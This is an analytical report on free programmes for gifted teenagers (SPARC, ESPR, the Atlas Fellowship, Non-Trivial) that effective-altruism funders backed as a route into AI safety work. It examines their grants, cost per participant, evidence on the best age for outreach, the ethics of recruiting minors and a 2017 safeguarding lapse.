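# SPARC, ESPR, the Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial: programmes for talented teenagers as a route into AI safety

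## Why funders look for future AI safety researchers in secondary school

SPARC, ESPR, the Atlas Fellowship and Non-Trivial are free programmes for unusually able secondary school students. Since the mid-2010s, funders who worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe have paid for them, hoping that some of the students will later work on preventing one. This work, called AI safety, includes policy work and alignment, which is technical research on getting AI systems to do what people intend.

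SPARC, the Summer Program on Applied Rationality and Cognition, is a residential camp in California that lasts about two weeks and first ran in 2012. ESPR, the European Summer Program on Rationality, started in 2016 on SPARC's model. It takes mathematically talented students aged 16 to 19 for ten days in Somerset, England, according to *The European Summer Program on Rationality (ESPR)*, a listing on Borderless. The Atlas Fellowship combined a summer programme with large scholarships. Non-Trivial guides teenagers through research projects online.

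Two overlapping communities back these programmes. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members try to work out, through evidence and argument, how to do the most good, and to act on what they find. The rationality community centres on the forum LessWrong and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a US nonprofit that runs reasoning workshops and was the first organisation to host SPARC and ESPR. The largest early funder was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It mainly advised Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, on where to give. Carina Initiatives also funds FABRIC, the Prague nonprofit that organises ESPR, and has funded Non-Trivial since 2025–2026.

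The camps present themselves as courses in reasoning. SPARC (2021) described its purpose as training talented students in quantitative skills that they can apply "to themselves and the world". When Open Philanthropy, SPARC's main funder, recommended $560,000 over two years for the camp, it was especially interested in the possibility that students would become more aware of effective altruism (EA) and the issues important to it. In July 2021 Open Philanthropy named SPARC and ESPR as examples of programmes that might lead young people into careers such as AI alignment research. A former student, advertising the camp on LessWrong in *SPARC applications are now live*, wrote that people around CFAR started it to interest maths students in AI alignment and EA, and that the focus widened later. This account is second-hand, but it fits what is known of the founders. *SPARC 2013 curriculum development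 workshop* lists Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt as organisers alongside CFAR. Both had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad and went on to work on AI safety.

Judging such programmes requires measuring both their counterfactual impact and their cost per participant. Counterfactual impact is the difference a programme makes compared with what its participants would have done without it. An olympiad medallist who would have become an AI safety researcher anyway adds nothing to this impact, even if they are an impressive alumnus. Cost per participant is spending divided by the number of participants, and the figure means little unless the reader knows which spending and which people it includes.

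### The argument for starting early

In *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Buck Shlegeris (2020) argued publicly for such outreach, with several points from Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grants for building the EA community. Shlegeris thought that people get harder to recruit as they age, at least from their thirties, and that the trend might extend below 18. Shlegeris also argued that teenagers have more free time, fewer organisations competing for it, and longer to practise the community's reasoning tools. They also have their big educational choices ahead of them. In the comments, Peter Hurford, who had thought a good deal about earlier school outreach, noted that students who hear of these ideas before university can choose their degree and internships accordingly.

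One of the listed advantages is Shlegeris's suggestion that young people may be easier to win over because "they have lower standards for whether someone is knowledgeable or interesting". That may well be true, but it is close to the reason critics object to recruiting minors.

Much of the post responds to pessimism about outreach to school students. Several people had tried to interest them in EA and had written up their failures. The best documented attempt was Students for High-Impact Charity (SHIC), which sent instructors into schools around Vancouver. In *SHIC Will Suspend Outreach Operations*, Baxter Bullock and Catherine Low (2019) reported that SHIC reached 2,580 students in 2018 through 106 workshops, mostly in ordinary social studies and maths classes. For 56% of the students, the programme was a single session of about 80 minutes; the others typically had three sessions. Teachers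 liked the programme. A quarter of the schools that SHIC contacted booked a workshop, and questionnaires before and after showed small improvements in knowledge and attitudes.

SHIC then sent 508 invitations to advanced workshops outside school. Seventeen students expressed interest, and five came to the first workshop. Two of those five came to the second, which was held on a cold, wet Sunday in December. SHIC suspended its outreach in 2019.

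Shlegeris argued that results like these are weak evidence about age, because a few hours of talks to a few hundred university students chosen more or less at random would be disappointing too. The EA groups that did well were at top universities, where they could choose among thousands of students whom admissions had already selected to some degree for curiosity and openness. Shlegeris thought school outreach should likewise find places with many promising people and keep them engaged for weeks or months.

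SHIC's numbers mostly support this reading, but many of the students invited to the first workshop had probably seen more than a taster, and still only about one invitation in a hundred brought anyone. Bullock and Low noted that 62% of the email addresses they held came from students who had taken the full programme, for whom giving an address was compulsory. They blamed the low turnout partly on crowded timetables and teenagers' limited use of email. The failure of a short, unselective programme does not show that a long, selective one would succeed. Shlegeris could point only to SPARC and ESPR as comparable examples, and knew "a decent number" of alumni working on the causes EA ranks highest, but conceded that causality is hard to establish.

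Selecting teenagers makes sense only if their ability predicts later achievement, and research on gifted students suggests it does. In *Improving Gifted Talent Development Can Help Solve Multiple Consequential Real-World Problems* (2021), Jonathan Wai and Benjamin Lovett reviewed long-running studies of the intellectually gifted, whom they define as roughly the top 5%. When their talents are fully developed, these students can earn doctorates, patents and university tenure at two to eight times the rate of the general population. The studies found no level above which more ability stops mattering. Groups chosen from the top 0.01% go on to accomplish more than groups from the top 1%, which is encouraging for a camp that looks for olympiad medallists.

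Early ability predicts how much someone will accomplish much better than it predicts their field, which is what a funder worried about AI is trying to influence. The achievements that Wai and Lovett describe range from science to law partnerships and published novels, and they note that many high achievers do not choose to work on major problems at all. The figure of two to eight times also compares gifted students with everybody else, whereas measuring counterfactual impact would require a comparison with equally gifted students who did not attend.

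Open Philanthropy found the general case good enough to act on. Ten months after Shlegeris's post, it called for proposals for camps, scholarships, seminars and similar programmes for people aged 15 to 25 who seemed especially able to reduce global catastrophic risks, such as those with unusual gifts in science, economics, philosophy, writing or debate. It preferred programmes that covered EA, rationality, catastrophic risks or longtermism (the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority), and that introduced students to people already doing the work. It hoped some programmes would grow to reach hundreds or even tens of thousands of young people a year. It also called this a sensitive area in which programmes could do harm, and asked for staff who would respect young people's intellectual autonomy.

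### How old were the people already involved?

Shlegeris's one piece of evidence from people further along was a show of hands at a workshop for a small group of fairly new longtermists. Shlegeris recalled that about two thirds said they had heard of EA before they were 18.

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, replied under the post that this sample did not look representative. In the 2019 EA Survey, an open questionnaire for people in the movement, respondents who rated their engagement five out of five had first heard of EA at a median age of 22. David Moss, who had analysed the data, added that about 15% of all respondents had first heard of it before 20 and under 5% before 18. The true figure for under-18s was probably lower, because ages were calculated from calendar years.

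That is far below two thirds. The low share of early starters may mean that outreach to teenagers works badly, but it could also reflect how few people were attempting it. A better test is to compare the engagement of early and later starters. Todd also did this, and first reported that average engagement was highest among people who got involved at 20, and that those who had started at 18 were no more engaged than those who had started at 40. Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy then went through the data and found a mistake. In the corrected version, people who got involved between 15 and 17 or at about 18 were substantially more engaged than those who began at 40. Todd called this an update in favour of outreach to young people.

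Moss found that engagement was highest among people who got involved in EA at 20 and fell gradually on either side. People who started at 18 or 19 reported about the same engagement as those who started at 21, and people who started at 17 about the same as those who started at 22 or 23. Those who started at 15 or 16 reported somewhat less, but there were so few of them that the estimates are imprecise. Moss doubted that early starters scored lower only because EA had little to offer them until they reached university. Early starters from the movement's first years were well into their twenties by 2019, and they too reported less engagement than people who had joined at 20.

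None of this measures how many teenagers stay involved. Someone who met EA at 16 and had dropped it by 19 is unlikely to fill in an EA survey. Hurford expected retention to be one of the hardest parts of school outreach, because recruits have all of university to drift away before doing any useful work. Hurford added that good students like to please adults in authority and may enthusiastically endorse views they do not hold very firmly. Todd doubted that EA advice adds much at school age, because sensible adults already tell teenagers to take quantitative subjects and aim for a good university. Todd thought it adds far more when someone is choosing which problem to work on, because some options are over 100 times better than others. Todd granted that four extra years to think about that choice could be valuable and wanted to see another organisation try school outreach, but preferred to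 put effort into top universities.

Open Philanthropy's own survey covered people more like those its funding was meant to produce. According to Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways*, in autumn 2020 it questioned about 200 invited people, most of whom it or its advisers expected to have unusually valuable careers. Their median age when they first encountered EA or related ideas was 20. While 27% had encountered them at 18 or younger, only 9% had done so by 16. These shares are not strictly comparable with the EA Survey's, because "related ideas" also included rationality and writing on extinction risk. Even so, this group seems to have encountered the ideas somewhat earlier than the wider movement, but much later than the people at Shlegeris's workshop.

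Open Philanthropy also asked respondents what the best age to hear would have been. The average answer was about 16, and many said that hearing earlier would have changed what they studied. Only five people wished they had heard later. Three of those five had heard at 18 or younger, about 6% of everyone who had heard that young. Rose suspected that some respondents had flattered or misremembered their younger selves, but still took the answers as a meaningful point in favour of school outreach.

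They deserve less weight than that. As Rose acknowledged, the survey is mainly a record of success stories, and anyone whom early contact had put off entirely would not be in it. Every respondent also found the ideas eventually, most of them without any school programme. They therefore describe the benefit of arriving a few years sooner, which is real but much smaller than the benefit of recruiting someone who would otherwise never have arrived.

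### Four years' delay, and much shorter forecasts

A recruit who is still at school takes longer to become useful. Shlegeris estimated the effect by assuming that a year of work on these problems loses 10% of its value for each year it is delayed. A first-year student at an American high school would start four years later than a first-year university student, so recruiting them is worth about 66% as much (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). To break even, recruiting the school student must cost about a third less. Shlegeris thought a saving of that size plausible but gave no cost figures.

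The relevant cost is per recruit rather than per participant. If a school programme and a university programme spend the same on each participant, the school programme has to turn about one and a half times as large a share of them into researchers to be equally cost-effective. This comparison is very sensitive to the discount rate. At 20% a year, the younger recruit is worth 41% as much as the older one, and at 30%, only 24%.

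In 2020 it was reasonable to apply a steady yearly discount for delay, but recent forecasts suggest something closer to a deadline. A student who is 16 at the end of 2026 will leave school in 2028 and, after a four-year degree, graduate in about 2032. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland, Brendan Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on it without any human researchers than employ the world's best human team without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If they are right, the student will graduate about five years after AI takes over AI safety research from humans.

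Others expect more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) interviewed Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. Erdil gave about a 20% chance, and Kokotajlo more than 50%, that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. If it came in exactly that year, and each year of work before it counted equally, today's 16-year-old would have eight useful years and a 20-year-old who graduates in 2028 would have twelve. That ratio is 67%, almost exactly what Shlegeris got from a 10% discount, so the earlier calculation still holds on Erdil's median.

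If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, the case for funding either student fails, because even the one who graduates in 2028 will be too late. Forecasts this short favour funding people who can already do the work over students of any age. They are a stronger argument against funding teenagers than older students only to the extent that the change is likely to come between 2028 and 2032, after the older student has started work and before the younger one has.

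A funder whose forecast fell halfway between Erdil's and Kokotajlo's would still see at least a one-in-three chance that AI will outperform every human expert by the time a student who applies to a camp this winter graduates. The main thing that could lower that chance is a deliberate slowdown. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial slowdown in their forecasts, but they argue urgently for one.

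All of this is relevant to decisions about new spending. A student who was 17 at the first European camp in 2016 is about 27 now, old enough to have finished a degree and chosen a career.

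## SPARC and ESPR: residential camps and the objection to recruiting minors

ESPR and SPARC each bring together about 30 students for ten or eleven days in summer and charge them nothing. FABRIC's announcement, *Apply to ESPR and PAIR 2026*, lists the 2026 ESPR for 26 July to 5 August. ESPR's venue is a 16th-century country mansion with about 20 bedrooms. Its *FAQ* describes the dozen or so staff as academics, entrepreneurs, musicians and forecasters who leave their normal lives for two weeks to teach. Students can come from any country, and travel scholarships are available. SPARC scheduled its 2026 camp for 22 July to 1 August at California State University East Bay.

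Both camps look mainly for mathematical ability. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC* (2016) noted that many SPARC students had scored near the top of the United States in maths competitions. When it asked for donations towards the 2026 camp, SPARC mentioned three recent students who had been to the International Mathematical Olympiad. ESPR also invites students who are passionate about philosophy, economics or history. Commenting on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Peter Hurford thought altruism and ambition were easier to identify in university students than in school students.

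ESPR's sessions cover game theory, cryptography, information theory, judgment under uncertainty, communication skills and AI. SPARC covers estimation, causal inference, topology and type theory, and offers AI safety classes taught by staff who have worked at MATS and BlueDot, which train people for the field. Students at both camps also run their own activities, and at SPARC they have built a zip line to carry food between buildings. FABRIC attributes much of the value to the company of curious people, and lists "Why do you believe what you believe, and when did it start?" among the camps' themes.

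The camps' content has changed over the years. *Unofficial ESPR Post-mortem*, by a 2016 participant who helped organise the 2017 camp, lists classes on machine learning, cognitive psychology, effective altruism, cryptocurrencies and salsa dancing. Chen's *Things SPARC* describes what a student and later counsellor learned there between 2013 and 2015. In 2018 Chen added a warning that SPARC had since changed direction substantially.

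### From EuroSPARC to FABRIC

ESPR began as EuroSPARC, an eight-day pilot with ten instructors and roughly 20 students. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,035,000 for CFAR, including $120,000 for the pilot, which it thought would probably not go ahead that year without the money. Open Philanthropy judged CFAR's management and operations to be below the standard it normally expected, but supported the organisation because it seemed to be drawing talented people into work on AI risk.

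The organisers renamed the camp ESPR and ran it in the UK in 2017 and 2018. According to PAIR's *FAQs*, Jan Kulveit became director in 2019 and operations moved to a new legal entity in Prague. More funding from 2022 onwards allowed the team to run several camps a year, and in 2023 the team put them all under the name FABRIC. PAIR, the Program on AI and Reasoning, is the most technical of these. It takes students aged 16 to 21 who know some basic programming, and covers how current AI systems work and how they relate to mathematical theories of the mind. FABRIC has also run a camp in Asia, and shares with SPARC a camp that alternates between Europe and the US.

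SPARC left CFAR later. CFAR still received grants for SPARC in August 2022, but by August 2024 SPARC could receive a grant in its own name. It is now a registered nonprofit.

### What the grants were for

| Awarded | Camp | Amount | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | SPARC | $304,000 | two years |
| 2016 | EuroSPARC | $120,000 | one pilot camp |
| May 2017 | ESPR | $340,000 | two years |
| 2018 | SPARC | $560,000 | two years |
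| about 2019 | ESPR | $510,000 | two years |
| August 2022 | SPARC | $700,000 | two years |
| probably late 2022 | ESPR | $4,715,000 | camps and an alumni residency |
| August 2024 | SPARC | $180,000 | exit grant |

Two of the dates are inferences. Open Philanthropy made the $510,000 grant when ESPR had "recently" become independent of CFAR, which suggests 2019 or soon after. As of July 2022, the EA Forum's *European Summer Program on Rationality* listed $510,000 as the total ESPR had received, so the $4,715,000 almost certainly came later. PAIR's account of growing resources suggests it still came in 2022.

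In 2016 Open Philanthropy admitted that SPARC's impact was hard to assess, because the camp was young and its students were still at school. It based its case for a grant on its high opinion of several instructors, the students' evident talent and the views of contacts who knew the camp. Four of the five key people running SPARC, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, were unpaid. Another reason for the grant was that it would pay half the salary of a logistics manager, which would give them more time for other work. Open Philanthropy's main reservation was that this manager would report to CFAR, whose management it doubted.

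The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, was already giving SPARC about $30,000 a year. The grant's project summary was much more direct about AI. It proposed a camp for "extraordinarily gifted" school students that would present AI safety research as a primary career option, so that the next generation of AI researchers would be "safety-conscious".

By 2022 SPARC's first students were old enough to have started careers, but Good Ventures' *Center for Applied Rationality — SPARC (2022)* cites no results. It gives only the belief that the camp "could encourage" students to pursue ideas related to EA and longtermism. The grants to ESPR rested on similar expectations. In 2017 Open Philanthropy expected that camp to orient students towards problems the funder considered important. Open Philanthropy's *SPARC — General Support* (2024) called its last payment to SPARC an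 "exit grant" for operations, part of a wider change in who funds these programmes.

The 2017 grant of $340,000 over two years came to roughly $4,250 per place at ESPR, which then took about 40 students a year. The full cost was probably higher, since this leaves out any other income, unpaid work and families' travel costs. SPARC's own figures for 2026 are similar, with running costs of $100,000 to $150,000 a year, or about $3,300 to $5,000 per student.

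The grants grew much faster than the number of students. At $4,250 each, $4,715,000 would pay for about 1,100 places, but ESPR reports almost 400 alumni in the ten years since the pilot. The four European grants total $5,685,000, or about $14,200 per alumnus. That figure includes the alumni residency in London and any unspent money, but excludes later funding from Carina Initiatives. SPARC's 2022 grant came to $350,000 a year, more than twice the top of the range SPARC now gives for its annual costs. Some of the difference may have gone to staff, alumni projects or reserves.

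SPARC reported $120,000 from "quant sponsors" (quantitative trading firms) for 2026 and said it did not want them to be its only sponsors. These firms compete with AI safety organisations for the same mathematicians. SPARC offers a class on markets taught by a former trader as well as its AI safety classes, so it may well lead some students into finance.

### What is known about the alumni

In the comments on *Some thoughts on EA outreach to high schoolers*, Ryan Carey was sceptical of Shlegeris's favourable impression of the alumni. Carey could not think of anyone in the UK or the rest of Europe who had attended SPARC, EuroSPARC or SHIC (the Vancouver schools programme) and was working full-time on EA. People in the San Francisco Bay Area had said the same until a couple of years earlier. He thought this suggested that fewer than 1% of participants converted, perhaps a lower share than at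 university groups.

That guess rests on very few people. The European camps of 2016 to 2018 had places for about 100 students, so a single alumnus Carey had overlooked would have brought their rate to 1%. Owen Cotton-Barratt answered that at least a couple of people at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre, had been through one of the programmes, though it was unclear whether the programme was the reason they were there. Carey accepted that four years was too short to judge ESPR, but thought that SPARC's early students should have shown results by then. He asked for American data, but nobody in the thread supplied any.

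Another commenter, Jsevillamol, had looked at the results of "similar programs" and felt excited about the career paths of a third of the participants. Jsevillamol added that the estimate was subjective, that there was an incentive to be optimistic, and that it was unclear how much of the success the programmes had caused. A few outstanding people probably account for most of the impact, so the conversion rate may be the wrong measure.

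Kulveit, by then ESPR's director, replied that students who were 16 to 19 at the first camp in 2016 were probably mostly still at university, and that ESPR was not optimising for the rate at which students joined EA. Six years later, age is a weaker excuse for the first few cohorts, but rapid growth has kept the average age of alumni down. ESPR says the vast majority of its alumni are at university or younger, and that they compose music, found startups, research AI and prove theorems.

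Carey's 1% and Jsevillamol's one in three are hard to compare, because working full-time on EA is a much narrower test than having an exciting career. Neither figure measures counterfactual impact, because students who apply to a rationality camp are already more likely than most to end up in AI safety. David Moss similarly suggested in a 2024 comment on *Joey's Quick takes* that many people who respond to outreach at school might have responded at university instead. Moss thought comparing outreach at different ages would be fairly straightforward, and regretted that so little of this had been done.

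The camps could learn more by following applicants who narrowly missed a place, but small numbers would make this slow. If 10% of participants and 5% of near misses went into AI safety, a study with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level would need about 430 people in each group, which is more than all of FABRIC's alumni.

### The objection to recruiting minors

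Whether anyone should try to change a 16-year-old's career is a separate question from whether the camps succeed in doing so. Joey Savoie, of the charity incubator AIM, wrote in 2024 that outreach to people under 20 was the one kind of EA outreach that "always makes me cringe". Savoie felt that it targeted the young and naive, which a movement with good ideas should not need to do. Savoie also gave the same reason as Hurford, that young recruits have years in which to lose interest. Savoie, who found EA in early adulthood, would have benefited significantly from hearing of it as a teenager, but thought that outreach to adults, such as TED talks, could have served the same purpose.

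Several people disagreed. The philosopher Richard Chappell agreed with Aristotle that moral education should start early, but wanted it to come from competent educators, which in his view excludes most people in EA. The commenter Larks pointed out that 19-year-olds are legally adults, and that primary schools already teach environmentalism and feminism. Jamie Harris, who had worked on related programmes for years, objected to the word "targeting" because five organisations (counting SPARC and ESPR as one) had together received tens of thousands of applications.

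A residential camp is quite different from a school as a place to teach children that it is good to help others, and better to help more. The idea itself is hard to object to, but schools teach it where parents can see and alongside many other ideas, while students at the camp spend ten days with older people they admire. Applications are also weaker evidence of consent than they look, because a student who applies to ESPR has asked for a free camp on reasoning and mathematics and may know nothing about what its funders hope it will lead to.

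Neel Nanda, who first attended ESPR at 17 and later led interpretability research at Google DeepMind, gave a more mixed account in 2020. Nanda called the camp "an incredibly positive experience" that had probably increased the good Nanda would do over a lifetime. But Nanda felt that outreach to school students was more ethically questionable than outreach at university, because teenagers are more impressionable, especially around people they respect. Nanda also knew people who had fairly negative experiences, much more with the rationality side than with EA, which the camp had not strongly emphasised.

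One commenter replied that somebody's values will influence teenagers anyway, so people in EA might as well share theirs with care. Nanda answered that most teenagers never encounter influence this strong and deliberate. Another commenter, Linch, thought EA's values were "more totalizing", meaning that they affect more of a person's life, and harder to move away from than most of the alternatives. Someone who accepts them fully may base their career, donations and friendships on them. *Pitfalls to consider when community building with young people* also warns that those who join early can find EA difficult to leave, and that it can fill roles in their lives that nobody intended. *The road you might want to take*, by someone who met EA at the end of school, describes how a ready-made community with a purpose seemed a "no-brainer" at an uncertain time, and gently advises students on these programmes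 to think harder about it.

Shlegeris favoured outreach but worried about how the rationality community in particular might affect teenagers. It can leave people feeling isolated from the rest of society and less willing to put up with dull coursework or university applications. Thinking about AI risk disorients some people, and the young may be more vulnerable. Others stop doing mathematics for fun because they feel they should be studying AI safety, and may become worse thinkers as a result. These concerns fit Nanda's report of where the bad experiences occurred.

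Jessica McCurdy, who had worked with the EA group at Yale, agreed with most of these concerns and thought they outweighed the benefits of purely rationality-based outreach. McCurdy preferred to teach mainly EA, with some rationality concepts and explicit lessons on keeping up other interests. This approach would also be more open with students about the purpose. ESPR, by contrast, has rationality in its name and puts little emphasis on EA.

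In 2021 Carey suggested bringing in experienced teachers. About a dozen people seemed to be working on school outreach, and Carey thought that if even a couple of them had taught at a selective school or a gifted programme, it could noticeably improve the summer programmes. Teachers would know more than most researchers about looking after teenagers. But Carey had in mind teachers who were committed to EA, and raised teaching's score for "advocacy potential" from two to five out of five because of the idea. A camp with such teachers would probably be safer and better run, but its influence on students would be at least as strong.

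Little of this discussion concerns parents. A commenter called tamgent asked what parents would think if their child gave away pocket money, moved country or changed career plans because of something they read about EA. Parents of a minor have more standing to object than parents of an adult, and could do so publicly. Tamgent treated this mainly as a risk to reputation, but parents also have a right to know what they are agreeing to. ESPR's information for parents covers travel, staff training and first aid. Its FAQ lists AI among the topics and names Carina Initiatives as the funder, but doesn't mention EA or AI safety careers.

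Kulveit says that ESPR does not aim to convert students. This is probably the best reply to the ethical objection, since a camp that lets students reach their own conclusions is not doing what Savoie dislikes. But it also weakens Open Philanthropy's case for funding the camp, which depended on students taking up particular problems.

### The safeguarding failure of 2017

A camp must keep teenagers safe whether or not EA's ideas suit them. In a 2019 account of its mistakes, CFAR said it had failed to do so at ESPR 2017. It had let a man assist at the camp although many of its staff had found his behaviour sometimes manipulative and dismissive of ordinary ethical norms. The staff did not yet know of any allegations of abuse.

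During the camp this man invited a student, who was a minor, to leave early and join him at Burning Man, a festival in the Nevada desert. He had first persuaded a CFAR staff member to ask the camp director for permission. Several other staff stepped in to prevent the trip, but the student had already decided not to go. The student does not believe the invitation caused any harm, and CFAR does not believe any student came to harm.

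CFAR stopped inviting him to youth programmes but did not ban him from its other events. In January 2018 a former partner reported alleged abuse to a semi-independent panel that CFAR had set up to decide who could attend. The panel advised against a ban in a report that left out the allegations for privacy reasons, and CFAR's leaders followed the advice. Public accusations came that September. CFAR found them credible, informed ESPR's students and their parents, and disbanded the panel. The staff member who had passed on the request left by mutual agreement in November 2018, and CFAR ruled out any future staff or volunteer role for that person.

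CFAR concluded that it had spent little time vetting volunteers and guests, and had undervalued procedures that still work when someone is manipulating the people who apply them. Nobody had searched online for the man's past writing, which might have shown that other communities had expelled him. CFAR promised to be more careful about whom it invited, and adopted policies to make it easier for staff to veto a guest or register a concern. These changes are sensible, and more careful invitations might have kept him away from the camp, but none of the changes is specific to minors, as background checks or limits on private contact with students would be.

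ESPR moved to its Prague organisation in 2019, though neither CFAR's account nor ESPR's history gives the incident as a reason. The following year, Shlegeris's post mentioned only in one line that abuse might arise if more organisations worked with minors in person. Matthew van der Merwe replied that it had already arisen at one of the two camps the post named, and called this "a terrible track record". He wanted strong assurance that organisers had learned the right lessons before anyone did more of this work. In 2021 the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports EA groups, asked anyone planning a programme for school students to tell its community health team. CEA (2021) thought such programmes might be very promising, but said they carried risks that are rarer with adults.

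ESPR now has a team member meet every minor at the airport, and some of its staff have certificates in first aid and crisis intervention. Those measures protect students from accidents and emergencies. The danger in 2017 came from someone the organisers had chosen, and protecting students from such a person depends on whom the organisers admit as staff and how readily colleagues can object.

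## The Atlas Fellowship: large scholarships and cost per participant

The Atlas Fellowship offered a free summer camp like those of SPARC and ESPR and, in its first year, a $50,000 scholarship for most students. Sydney Von Arx, Jonas Vollmer and Ashley Lin started it in 2022 for about 100 students aged 14 to 19 from anywhere in the world. Von Arx's *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2022) lists two funders, Open Philanthropy and the FTX Future Fund. The Future Fund gave away money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November 2022. The founders reasoned that many of the world's problems need more talented people, and that much of the talent is still at school, trying to impress universities.

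Marginal Revolution's *For high schoolers* (2022) reproduces a tweet of 29 March announcing the fellowship, with a deadline of 10 April, 12 days later. Anyone whose nominee won a place received $500, but the organisers explained under *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* that nominations played no part in admissions.

### Puzzles, essays and AI risk

Applying took about five hours. According to the programme page kept below the Atlas Fellowship's *November 2023 Update* (2023), the 2023 application began with a test of 30 to 60 minutes. In a sample puzzle, Aisha is analysing Brett's genes, Brett is analysing Carmen's, and Carmen is analysing Darius's. Brett has a certain gene, Aisha and Darius lack it, and nobody knows whether Carmen has it. The question is whether anyone with the gene is analysing someone without it. The answer is yes. If Carmen has the gene, Carmen is analysing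 Darius, who lacks it. If Carmen lacks it, Brett, who has it, is analysing Carmen.

Candidates who got through spent two to five hours answering short written questions, such as whether aliens would be more likely to enjoy human food or human music, and then had one or more video interviews. Four pupils from the Perse, a private school in Cambridge, England, won places in 2022. In the school's report, *Atlas Fellowship* (2022), they recalled having to choose an unsolved problem and describe a first approach to it. They also recalled having to predict the population in the year 3000, possibly including digital people, and one pupil's upper estimate was 50 quintillion.

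The 2022 application also asked candidates to analyse an essay on AI risk, according to a fellow whom Atlas later hired as a junior counsellor. This fellow thought that the large prize gave applicants a strong reason to understand the argument and build a good counterargument, and that many had never seriously considered the subject before. If so, Atlas reached far more people through its application than through its camps. Lumiere Education's *All You Need to Know About Becoming an Atlas Fellow*, a blog post by a company that sells research programmes to students, reports 128 fellows from more than 7,000 applicants. Atlas itself never reported that many fellows in a year, so these figures are only a rough guide.

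In 2022, the Atlas Fellowship ran five 11-day camps, four in Berkeley, California, and one near Oxford. *High schoolers can apply to the Atlas Fellowship* (2023), the following year's announcement, lists rationality, markets, mathematical modelling, agency and integrity as core subjects. Electives included the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), machine learning, game theory, poverty and climate change, though the 2023 website advertised a "special focus on artificial intelligence". Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Program*, a copy of the programme page, also lists an elective on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Sessions took up four to seven hours a day. They were all optional, as was the camp itself.

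The organisers said that they selected for rationality, intelligence and agency rather than agreement with their values, and that they did not design the programme to change career plans. But Open Philanthropy funded Atlas to help students pursue "highly impactful careers", and counted the grant as part of its work to grow the community of people who reduce global catastrophic risks. ESPR's organisers and funders had differed in much the same way.

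### How fellows could draw and spend the money

In 2022 most fellows won $50,000, while fellows in a separate Indian programme won $12,000 and finalists received $1,000 and five books. Atlas held the after-tax amount in trust until a fellow turned 18. The fellow could then take the whole sum at once, or request some each year for a stated purpose and receive the rest after finishing an undergraduate degree. Yearly requests were meant to stop universities from cutting a student's financial aid because of the scholarship.

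Atlas let fellows spend the scholarship on tuition, textbooks, technology, professional travel and living costs during unpaid internships. One founder insisted that the money was for education only, but readers of the rules pointed out that nobody would check how fellows spent a lump sum. In 2023 Atlas cut the main scholarship to $10,000. Fellows could also apply to a separate Atlas Fund for quick grants and investments in their projects and start-ups.

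In 2024, after the programme had ended, Atlas was still paying out earlier awards on request for approved academic or professional expenses, according to its statement in Impala's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which reproduces US tax filings.

### The funders and the FTX money

Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the Atlas Fellowship in March 2022, paid through the Centre for Effective Altruism. It recommended another $1.8 million that December and $2 million in 2023. As of July 2022, the EA Forum's *Atlas Fellowship* page also listed $5 million from the FTX Future Fund.

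It is unclear whether Atlas received that $5 million in full, or kept it. Atlas reported $13.2 million in contributions from 2022 to 2024. Open Philanthropy's grants total $8.8 million, so at least $4.4 million came from elsewhere. Grantable's *Atlas Fellowship Inc*, which collects grants from tax filings, lists four payers, none of them an FTX organisation. But one of the largest, the National Philanthropic Trust, manages accounts that let donors give without appearing as the payer.

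Atlas also recorded no debt to FTX's creditors, who might have tried to recover the grant. Almost all its liabilities at the end of 2022 were scholarships it had promised but not yet paid. The lack of a recorded debt could mean that FTX never paid the grant it had pledged, that Atlas had already returned the money, or that Atlas expected to keep it.

### What each participant cost

Atlas filed two tax returns for 2022. The first, summarised in Cause IQ's *Atlas Fellowship*, reported expenses of $3.53 million. The revised return reported $8.11 million, according to Impala. The difference of $4.58 million is almost the same as the $4.56 million in unpaid awards on the year-end balance sheet, so the first return evidently left out awards that Atlas had promised but not yet paid. Impala lists the revised figures under 2023, but Lucido Data's *Atlas Fellowship Inc* lists them under 2022, and they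 match Atlas's opening balance for 2023. The 2023 figures below come from Intellispect's *Atlas Fellowship*.

| | 2022 (revised) | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Total expenses | $8.11 million | $4.46 million |
| Scholarships and other grants | $6.11 million | $1.02 million |
| Students who attended | 106 | 88 |
| Expenses per attending student | $76,500 | $50,600 |
| The same, without grants | $18,900 | $39,000 |

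Atlas reported in its tax returns that it hosted 106 students in 2022, but its website and its 2023 announcement both gave 111. Most likely, 111 students won the fellowship and five did not come. Attendance was optional, and in 2023 Atlas awarded 99 fellowships but hosted only 88 students. The explanation remains a guess, because the announcement calls all 111 "participants". The choice of count makes little difference to the cost, which is about $73,100 per student if there were 111.

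After Open Philanthropy's second grant, a SPARC alumnus whom Atlas had rejected used the EA Forum to question the fellowship's spending. The critic added up the promised awards: 100 scholarships of $50,000, 20 of $12,000, 500 finalists' prizes of $1,000 and a fund of $1 million. These come to $6.74 million before any spending on instructors, venue or travel. With those included, the critic estimated the cost at $80,000 to $90,000 per fellow.

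The critic's estimate was a good one. It is a little above the figure from the revised return, but the return probably understates the cost. Atlas reported only $171,000 in salaries and benefits for 2022, compared with roughly $750,000 for 2023, so another organisation may have paid some of the staff in the first year.

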